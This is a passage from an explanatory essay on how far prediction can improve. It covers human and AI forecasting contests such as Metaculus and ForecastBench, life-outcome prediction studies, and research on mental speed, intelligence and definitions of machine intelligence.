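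Other critics found failures that do matter for forecasting. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. These superhuman abilities make it a worse predictor of people. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur generates choices itself, its behaviour departs systematically from people's. To forecast a person's next choice, a model can use their real record up to that moment, but to forecast the next hundred, it has to build on its own guesses.

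### Models of particular people

Centaur predicts what a typical participant with a given record would do. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) tried to model specific individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered a long social survey as the person interviewed. The participants also answered the survey themselves, and again two weeks later.

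The models matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues emphasise the ratio of these figures, which makes the models 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. The 81 per cent is also a rough guide to the irreducible error. If someone's answers change that much in a fortnight without any obvious cause, a machine that knows only the first set can't be expected to do much better than 81 per cent.

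A later and larger set of tests was less favourable. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from detailed data about each person, then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but models given only a person's demographic details, such as age and sex, did just as well. The correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it represented was only about 0.2.

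High accuracy and low correlation can easily occur together. Suppose eight people in ten would buy a product. A model that predicts "buy" for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, but it can't identify the two who would refuse. The detailed data raised the correlation, so personal information helped, as it did when researchers adapted a chess program to one player's games. But most of the apparent accuracy came from knowing what people in general would say.

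### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues set up the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to see how well researchers could predict the lives of American teenagers. The data came from a survey of more than 4,200 families who, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), gave six interviews over 15 years. Salganik's team published the results in 2020.

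Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two concerned the child: school grades and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The others were whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. Contestants received about 12,000 pieces of information on every family, from the child's birth to age nine, along with the age-15 outcomes for half the families, and had to predict the rest. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018), by a team that came first on three outcomes, describes expanding the data to more than 20,000 features per family, with only 2,121 families to learn from.

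The organisers scored the predictions with

*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)<sup>2</sup>/Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *y* is a family's actual outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

None of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions did well. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, a figure that *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) also gives, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the squared errors were 20 per cent smaller than they would be if the team had always predicted the average. This makes the typical error only about 11 per cent smaller, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. With a score of 0.05, the typical error was 2 or 3 per cent smaller.

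Salganik and his colleagues had also prepared a simple model for comparison. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus one measurement from age nine closely related to the outcome. The best teams used thousands more variables and modern machine learning, but beat it only slightly. Different methods also tended to mispredict the same families, which suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem.

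*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict by automating the process and applying it to hundreds of outcomes from the same survey. Those predictions were also poor.

### Why the errors remained

The low scores had several possible explanations, which *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists. Social scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. To choose between explanations like these, it helps to split the error. Let *m*(*x*) be the average outcome among all the families that could have the same survey record, *x*. For a new family, the expected squared error of a prediction *ŷ* is

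E[(*y* − *ŷ*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*y* − *m*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] + E[(*m*(*x*) − *ŷ*)<sup>2</sup>].

The first term is irreducible error, which exists because families with identical records still turn out differently. The second is learning error, which exists because the forecaster has to estimate *m*(*x*). With 12,000 answers per family and 2,121 families, hardly any two records are alike, so learning error could be large. Data on more families would reduce it, but only new information about each family would reduce the first term.

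*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) looked for both kinds of error by interviewing families. Sixteen researchers carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, using the Challenge's results to choose families that were likely to be informative. An interviewer can learn about things that the survey didn't ask about or that happened after it. For example, if a girl's grades collapse at 14 because her grandmother dies, no method of analysis can find the death in data that end at age nine. The study concluded that people should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

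That conclusion applies to the data researchers usually have. The interviews revealed some causes, so a forecaster with a richer and more recent record could presumably do better. A faster computer with the same survey could not do better. An ordinary regression on four variables, which a computer runs in a fraction of a second, came close to the best result from 160 teams.

### The regularity of people's movements

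*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010) seems to suggest the opposite. Chaoming Song and colleagues used three months of mobile phone records to follow 50,000 people from one phone tower's area to another. They calculated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location 93 per cent of the time.

The calculation uses entropy, which measures how many bits of uncertainty remain about where someone will be next, given where he has been. For a typical person it was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing at random between 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.7, places. If someone visits *N* places and has entropy *S*, the highest possible hit rate, Π, satisfies

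*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1),

where *H*(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast will be right. With 0.8 bits and, say, 75 places, Π comes to 0.93. This is a ceiling that the data allow, and not the score of an actual program. A much simpler rule, which guesses the place where the person is most often found at that hour of the week, was right about 70 per cent of the time.

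The two studies are consistent because they involve very different forecasts. Song's forecaster has the person's location from an hour ago and months of data on his habits. Most people sleep at home and go to the same workplace, so the pattern repeats every day. The Challenge's forecaster has to predict a one-time outcome six years ahead. In the weather formula, a longer forecast also gives errors more time to grow. A mobility study would be more like the Challenge if it predicted where people would be living in six years.

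The scores also measure different things. If six families in a hundred are evicted, a forecaster who predicts that nobody will be is right 94 per cent of the time, close to Song's 93 per cent, but identifies none of the families at risk and has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of zero or slightly below. Much of Song's figure likewise consists of predicting that people will be in their usual places, although the exceptions are often what a forecaster most wants to know.

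### Scoring forecasts of world events

Nobody can collect a thousand repetitions of next year's election, so forecasters of world events usually give probabilities. The Brier score, which *ForecastBench* (2024) uses to compare language models, is the squared difference between the probability and what happened:

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

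Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that a government will fall, a 70 per cent chance that a strike will end this month, and a 20 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. The government falls, the strike goes on, and the bank leaves rates alone. The three scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is *q*, the average score for saying *p* is

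*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is zero when *p* equals *q*, so honest forecasters do best. The second part is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 per cent chance it is 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster can't get below that on average. But *q* depends on what the forecaster knows, as with the man who usually orders coffee.

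In early ForecastBench results, the best human forecasters outperformed the machines. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives scores, where lower is better, of 0.121 for the general public, 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), 0.136 for the best language model working without the crowd's forecast, and 0.122 for the best model working with it. In 2025, *AIA Forecaster* described a system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, part of the evidence came from old ForecastBench questions, and it is hard to test a machine on past events without leaking some information about the answers. Contests on events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem.

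### AI systems against expert forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such contests between AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters whom it has chosen for their records. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another, and compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability/Pro team's probability).

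If the bots gave an event a 60 per cent chance, the Pros gave it 75 per cent and it happened, the bots score −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table converts each season's average score into how far the bots' probability fell short of the Pros'.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
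|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports the latest result. The Pros' lead and the change since spring were both so small that luck could easily have produced them. Individual Pros still took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

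On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. This result is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, because anyone can enter the Cup and the people who do are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

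ForecastBench produced a similar result, which drew more argument. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute also tested whether the system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data were quite compatible with no difference.

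But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the machines answered later questions, so the institute had to estimate how the people would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving machines with people's performance from two years earlier. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The Metaculus matches avoid this weakness because the people and the bots forecast the same questions at about the same time, and those matches also ended nearly tied.

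Equal accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't extend to conditional ones, such as how voters would react if a government cut a benefit. A machine would need to answer such questions to influence people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

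### What produced the gains

Speed alone can't explain the change. The bots of 2024 and early 2025 also answered far faster than people, yet they lost clearly in three seasons out of four.

Better models explain part of the bots' improvement. Metaculus runs dozens of bots with the same instructions but different language models, and in spring 2026 the best of them used GPT-5.1, which was released after the bots' heavy defeat in mid-2025. The programs around the models also improved. The top bot with Metaculus's simple instructions fell from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026, because rival developers had learned to break a question into parts, search for evidence on each and check the result. Metaculus reached a similar conclusion from a survey of developers in autumn 2025, finding that these design choices make a larger difference once everyone has a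 leading model.

Longer reasoning also improved forecasts. In eight comparisons, Metaculus ran the same model with ordinary and high reasoning effort, and the high-effort version won all eight. If effort made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries, although the comparisons shared the same questions and so were not fully independent. This is the best evidence in these contests that more computing per question improves a forecast.

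The effect of extra information depends on the kind of information. Changing the search service made no clear difference to eleven bots that used the same model, and the service Metaculus normally uses was not clearly better than no search. Market prices made a large difference. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, where contestants see the market's price for each market question. On the index it uses, always saying 50 per cent scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

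Of the 527 entries in that analysis, 442 did significantly worse than copying the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. A good part of the machines' accuracy on market questions therefore comes from people who had already bet on the answer. The forecasts can still be useful, but they are weaker evidence that a machine can foresee events by itself.

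Averaging many forecasts brings a modest gain. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12. Weak members explain some of that, but averaging has a limit even when every forecast is equally good. If each forecast has an error with variance *s*<sup>2</sup>, and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has an error with variance

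*s*<sup>2</sup>(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If the errors in different runs have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five runs reduces the variance to 68 per cent of a single run's, and averaging a million reduces it to 60 per cent. A much faster machine could easily do the million runs, but averaging them wouldn't remove an error they all share.

The best case for speed comes from a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He calls speed and capacity the machines' main advantage, because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. People fall back on judgement when a full analysis would take too long, and a machine doesn't have to. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. A person with a deadline leaves most of the evidence unread,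 so a faster reader of equal skill will find more of it and can forecast better.

In the contests, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half, yet the two teams were about equally accurate. With the same hour and a half, the Pros might well have lost. The bots' speed matters for questions that need a quick answer. Their forecasts were also far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

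### How close people are to the limit

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that even the best possible forecasts of such events would have large errors, and that human forecasters are already close to this limit. On this view, forecasting differs from chess, where machines had plenty of room to improve on human play.

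The results so far fit their prediction, because the machines have caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. But the results would look the same if the machines were on their way to passing people and happened to be level with them in 2026. The bots made up nearly 19 points between the middle of 2025 and spring 2026, and gained about one more by summer. That could be the start of a plateau or just noise in one season's results. Language models also learn from what people write and take market prices into account, so they might share human errors and settle near the human level even if much better forecasts are possible.

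A 2010 study supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Daniel Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on American football and 6 per cent on film earnings. If large crowds with money at stake can hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps little more about these outcomes can be predicted.

Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He argues that football is a poor guide to how predictable politics is, because sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to make teams equal. He calculates that the best forecasts in the sports data beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13. Treating the sports figure as the limit for world events would therefore underestimate the possible improvement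 by a factor of about three.

Alexander then tries to estimate how much forecasting can still improve, using analogies to past advances such as the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. For a market at 50 per cent on an event that will in fact happen, he calculates that the best possible AI would put the probability at 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the analogy, which is still far from certainty. He admits that the arithmetic is rough and that AI did some of it, so the figures are only illustrative. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best people.

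The Metaculus matches contain a further clue. In spring the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the teams ended nearly level while disagreeing about many questions. When two forecasters say *a* and *b*, the Brier score of their average is

½(*a* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> + ½(*b* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> − ¼(*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>.

The last term is always a gain. If one forecaster says 60 per cent and the other 80, their average beats the mean of their two scores by 0.01, whatever happens. So when two equally accurate forecasters disagree, averaging their forecasts does better than either alone, and they can't both be at the limit set by their combined information. This counts against the strict version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. A milder version could still be true, since the gain from typical disagreements may be small. Some forecasters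 already combine human and machine forecasts. One who works at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats its system as another professional whose opinion helps to improve his own.

### Expert skill and the need for feedback

Before any of these contests, Kaj Sotala argued in general terms that prediction could improve beyond the human level, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepts that long-range forecasts break down, as they do for the weather, but argues that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are near it.

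His evidence comes from research on experts. They usually outperform novices by recognising familiar situations rather than by considering more options. A fire chief recognises a type of fire, knows at once which signs matter and what to expect next, and mentally simulates a plan only when the situation is strange. This skill comes from practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback every day and become very good. Intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right, and in some fields like theirs, experienced people do little better than beginners.

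Practice doesn't help when the world is too irregular. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts for many years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, conclude that such forecasting is impossible. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could say how.

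Over months, however, skill makes a clear difference. Tetlock's later project found the superforecasters, who had no special knowledge of most questions but beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret data. After a year, their Brier score was 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the project's other forecasters (half the figures Sotala gives, because his scale runs from 0 to 2). Their forecasts for 300 days ahead were about as good as other people's for 60 or 100 days, depending on the account. Before then, the analysts' record might have looked like the limit of forecasting accuracy.

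Sotala infers that a machine with better representations and better mental simulation could predict better than people, even if neither can predict the distant future. The inference is sound. Superforecasters showed that the people they outperformed were well short of the limit, which makes it plausible that superforecasters are too, but their results don't show how much further prediction could improve. Their methods also suggest that their success depends more on skill than on speed. Asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, one superforecaster began by listing what would have to be true for the answer to be yes, and what would make it no.

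Machines can learn such skills from past events in a way that people can't. A developer can give a bot only the information available before an event, let it forecast, show it the answer, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. If its training data don't already reveal the answers, a fast machine can go through thousands of old questions in the time it takes for one new question to be resolved. This removes much of the wait for feedback that holds human forecasters back, at least on questions that resemble past ones.

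There is no such archive for long-range forecasts about new developments. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and, after five, put the chance at 7 per cent. It could take up to fourteen years before anyone can score that forecast.

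## Speed in tests of human and machine intelligence

The forecasting bots answered much faster than people long before they became as accurate. But people who react quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and some psychologists think mental speed is a large part of what makes a person intelligent. If they are right, a machine that thinks faster than people might be more intelligent for that reason alone. That would strengthen the claim that more thinking per second improves prediction.

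### Reaction times and test scores

Psychologists measure mental speed with tasks so easy that almost anyone would get them right given enough time. In a simple reaction test, a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears. A choice test has several possible signals, each with its own button. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, collected results from 172 studies with 53,542 participants. According to Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, the correlations between reaction time and general intelligence ranged from −0.22 for simple reactions to −0.40 for a choice among eight signals. The correlations are negative because people with higher intelligence scores tend to have shorter reaction times.

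Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.24, near the weak end of that range, accounts for about 6 per cent. Guessing people's test scores from their reaction times would then give a typical error only 3 per cent smaller than guessing the average for everyone. At 0.40 the share is 16 per cent, and the typical error is 8 per cent smaller.

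Der and Deary tested 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, in three groups aged about 30, 50 and 69. The table gives their results for the youngest and oldest groups, without the minus signs. The last column shows how often the quicker of two randomly chosen people would also have the higher test score, if both measures followed bell curves.

| Reaction test | Correlation | Variation accounted for | Quicker person scores higher |
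|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, age 30 | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Simple, age 69 | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |
| Choice of four, age 30 | 0.44 | 19% | 65% |
| Choice of four, age 69 | 0.53 | 28% | 68% |

When Der and Deary combined all three groups, the correlation for choice reactions was 0.58, higher than in any single group. Older people react more slowly and score lower on the test, so a sample of mixed ages makes the link look stronger than it is among people of the same age.

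The separate figures could also be too low or too high. Reaction times vary from one occasion to the next, which makes any real link with intelligence look weaker. When people repeated the simple test, their two results correlated at only 0.67. Allowing for that, and for the smaller error in the intelligence test, raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.38. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that, in research generally, single tasks typically share about 10 per cent of their variation with intelligence tests, but that this strongly understates the relationship, and psychologists now use batteries of tasks.

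The Scottish intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds a question, so a quick person could get to more of them. Some of the correlation may therefore be between two measures of speed.

### The case that mental speed underlies intelligence

As *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* explains, the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed that the speed of elementary mental operations contributes to *g*, rather than merely correlating with it. Psychologists infer *g*, the general factor, from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. On his account, someone who quickly takes in information and retrieves it from memory should also do better on harder tasks that depend on those operations.

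Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, argue that plain reaction times hide much of the relationship between speed and intelligence, because they mix the time taken to see the signal, make a decision and move the finger. To separate these, researchers use the diffusion model, which treats a decision between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. When the total reaches one of two limits, the person gives the corresponding answer. The *drift rate* is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct limit. In several studies, the correlation between drift rate and intelligence was between 0.60 and 0.90, which would account for 36 to 81 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

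Recordings of brain activity suggest something similar. One study measured the timing of signals associated with evaluating what a person has seen, updating memory and choosing a response, and found that it explained about 80 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Earlier signals, from the first stages of seeing, came no sooner in people with higher scores. Research that followed children over time also fits Jensen's view. Schubert and Frischkorn describe how changes in the brain's nerve fibres lead to changes in processing speed, then in working memory, and then in reasoning.

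These results are much stronger than those for reaction times alone, but the drift rate may not measure speed. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, point out that the drift rate measures only progress towards the correct answer. A person who collects information quickly but can't tell what is relevant will have a low drift rate.

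They used a second model that keeps a separate total of evidence for each answer. Suppose one person gathers three units of evidence a second for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, while another gathers five and three. The second person is faster overall, averaging four units to the first person's two, but both favour the right answer by the same margin of two. In their simulations, overall speed affected almost only how soon the answer came, while the margin mainly affected how often it was right. They fitted both models to three groups of people, the largest of which had more than 9,000 children, and concluded that the drift rate mostly reflects the margin. If so, the high correlations show that intelligent people are good at picking out what matters, and are much weaker evidence about how fast they think.

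The diffusion model can also show what extra speed would do by itself. Let *v* be the drift rate, *s* the strength of the noise and *a* the distance between the limits. If the total starts halfway between them, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e<sup>−*va*/*s*²</sup>).

Running the whole process *k* times faster multiplies both *v* and *s*<sup>2</sup> by *k*, so *k* cancels out. The answers come sooner but are right exactly as often.

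But a faster mind could use the time it saves to gather more evidence, by setting the limits further apart. If a mind that is right 73 per cent of the time becomes ten times faster and still spends as long on each decision on average, it will be right about 99 per cent of the time. This assumes that the noise comes from the mind's own processing, so that more thinking brings fresh evidence. If the noise is in the world, as in a blurred photograph, extra processing adds nothing once the mind has extracted the available information.

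### An attempt to make people faster

Correlations between people can't settle whether speed causes intelligence. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tested this by using nicotine to speed people up. They gave volunteers nicotine and a placebo through the skin at different times, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was being used. The volunteers then did a memory task, checking whether an item had been on a short list. With nicotine they responded faster, and a brain signal linked to processing the item came earlier, but the researchers found no effect on their intelligence-test scores.

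They conclude that speed does not cause intelligence, and that structural properties of the brain probably produce both. That would explain both why speed and intelligence are correlated in people and why a drug can change one without the other.

The evidence that nicotine had no effect on test scores is weaker than the paper's title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports 47 participants. If nicotine had no effect, a difference in test scores at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, not far above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The estimated effect on test scores was also more than half as large as the effect on reaction times.

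A small speed-up should produce only a small gain. If nicotine made each volunteer faster by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), and if speed and intelligence had a correlation of 0.5 that was entirely causal, scores would rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. With 47 people and a fairly reliable test, chance alone would typically move the average by about one point. So the experiment is evidence against a large effect of speed but could easily have missed a modest one.

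If brain structure produces both quick reactions and high intelligence, the correlation between them in people is a poor guide to machines. A quick reaction would then be a sign of a well-organised brain, whereas moving a program to a faster chip changes its speed without changing how it is organised.

### Quick on easy questions, slow on hard ones

The reaction tests also use questions that require no thought. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, studied 1,176 people who had taken a test of 24 pattern puzzles, ranging from very easy to very hard, with no time limit. Solving a hard puzzle requires working out several hidden rules and remembering those already found while looking for the next.

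People with higher general intelligence were faster on two separate tests of simple processing speed. But people who solved more of the puzzles took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72. This could simply be because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only high scorers reach the questions at the end, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people's times on each question separately. High scorers were faster on the first eight questions and slower on the other sixteen.

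To explain this, they built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains, each fitted to that person's scans. In simulations, decision circuits with better synchronised inputs took longer than those with poorly synchronised inputs, because they combined more evidence before settling on an answer, and they made fewer mistakes. The models show that such a trade-off between speed and accuracy could arise in a brain, but not that it caused the differences between these people. Lucky guesses may also have played a part, since a low scorer who gets a very hard puzzle right is more likely to have guessed, and guessing is quick.

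The high scorers were quicker on simple tasks, so they weren't slow thinkers. They apparently did more thinking before they answered. The result therefore weakens the case for speed less than it seems to, since a machine that ran the same steps a thousand times faster would finish a hard puzzle before a hasty person had guessed. It does give a reason not to treat a quick answer as a sign of intelligence, because people who answered the hard puzzles quickly had more often stopped too early. Schirner and colleagues also cite evidence that training people's processing speed doesn't improve their performance on other tests.

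### Definitions of machine intelligence

A definition of intelligence for machines has to say whether speed counts, because engineers can change a machine's speed without changing its answers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one of the best-known definitions in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explains that the measure gives every agent a score between zero and one. In symbols,

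Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total score in that environment, scaled to be at most one. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. The formula adds up the agent's results over all the environments a computer could generate and gives simpler ones more weight.

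If there are just two environments, with shortest programs of three and five digits, their weights are 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.125, and 2<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.031. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.9 in both gets a higher total, about 0.141. A program that can only play chess would do badly on this measure for the same reason.

The formula has no term for time. The agent and the environment take turns with no time limit, so an agent that takes a century over a move scores the same as one that makes the same move in a microsecond. AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computation, gets the highest score. A faster real machine can still score higher than a slower one if it has to move within a certain time and uses the extra computation to choose better moves.

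By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts speed directly. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a leading theory from psychology, it divides human ability into ten components, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. One component is speed at simple tasks such as reading, writing, arithmetic, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer.

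They scored two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| All ten components | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled while the score for speed stayed the same. Both models got less than a third of the marks for speed, despite running on chips that complete about a billion cycles a second. Even with full marks for speed, GPT-5 would have reached only 64 per cent. The equal weights are chosen rather than measured, but on this scale a machine that improved only in speed would soon have no more points to gain.

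Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten human abilities, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, but not speed. They consider speed partly cognitive, since a good strategy solves a problem sooner, but say it does not fit perfectly as a cognitive faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They still want researchers to measure it across all ten abilities, because a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and a system that fixes a programming error in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Legg co-wrote the paper, which treats speed as separate from the abilities themselves, so his position has changed little since 2007.

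Stuart Russell objects to definitions that ignore the machine. Perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the best possible action, is a useless target for AI because no computer can work out the best action even in chess. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, proposes *bounded optimality* instead. A real machine has finite speed and finite memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs. The one to aim for is the program that does best on that machine in the environments where it will work:

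*p*\* = argmax<sub>*p* ∈ *P*(*M*)</sub> *V*(*p*, *M*, *E*),

where *M* is the machine, *P*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, *E* is the class of environments and *V* is how well a program does there. The world keeps changing while the machine computes, so a program that finds an excellent answer too late gets a poor score.

For example, suppose a car has 100 ms to respond to a hazard. Program A takes 20 ms and responds well 90 per cent of the time. Program B would respond well 99 per cent of the time but takes 200 ms, which is too long, so A is the better program on this computer. On a computer ten times faster, B takes 20 ms and becomes the better program. The best program for a faster computer is never worse than the best one for a slower computer, because the faster computer can always run the same program and wait. But the car will still respond well 90 per cent of the time until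 somebody finds B and installs it.

Bounded optimality also explains why thinking time is worth managing. Russell notes that a chess program may examine billions of lines of play, while a person considers a few dozen at most and skips foolish replies by the opponent. He wants machines to choose their computations in the same way, starting with those likely to improve the decision soonest.

Unlike these definitions, the one in Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes prediction the core of intelligence. Chen compares six definitions and settles on a combination of two abilities, predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. If we accept this, greater intelligence tends to bring better prediction by definition. But we would still have to show that a faster machine is more intelligent, which on Chen's definition requires evidence that it predicts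 better or gains more from its predictions. The two abilities don't always go together, since Stockfish gains a great deal in games against people whose moves it predicts badly.

### Speeding up the agent, its world or both

Hutter, whose measure of intelligence leaves speed out, examined the relationship between speed and intelligence more closely in his 2012 paper. He imagines an agent that observes its environment, thinks and acts, and asks what happens if the agent, the environment or both run faster. To compare these cases, suppose that at normal speed the agent performs 1,000 steps of thought and receives ten observations a second.

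| What runs ten times faster | Steps of thought per second | Observations per second | Steps per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent and environment | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Environment only | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Agent only | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

If an agent and its environment both speed up, the agent makes the same decisions as before, as in Sandberg's example of a world that speeds up as a whole. Hutter adds that simulated people in a virtual world could notice such a change only by observing the real world, where people would appear slower to them but no less intelligent.

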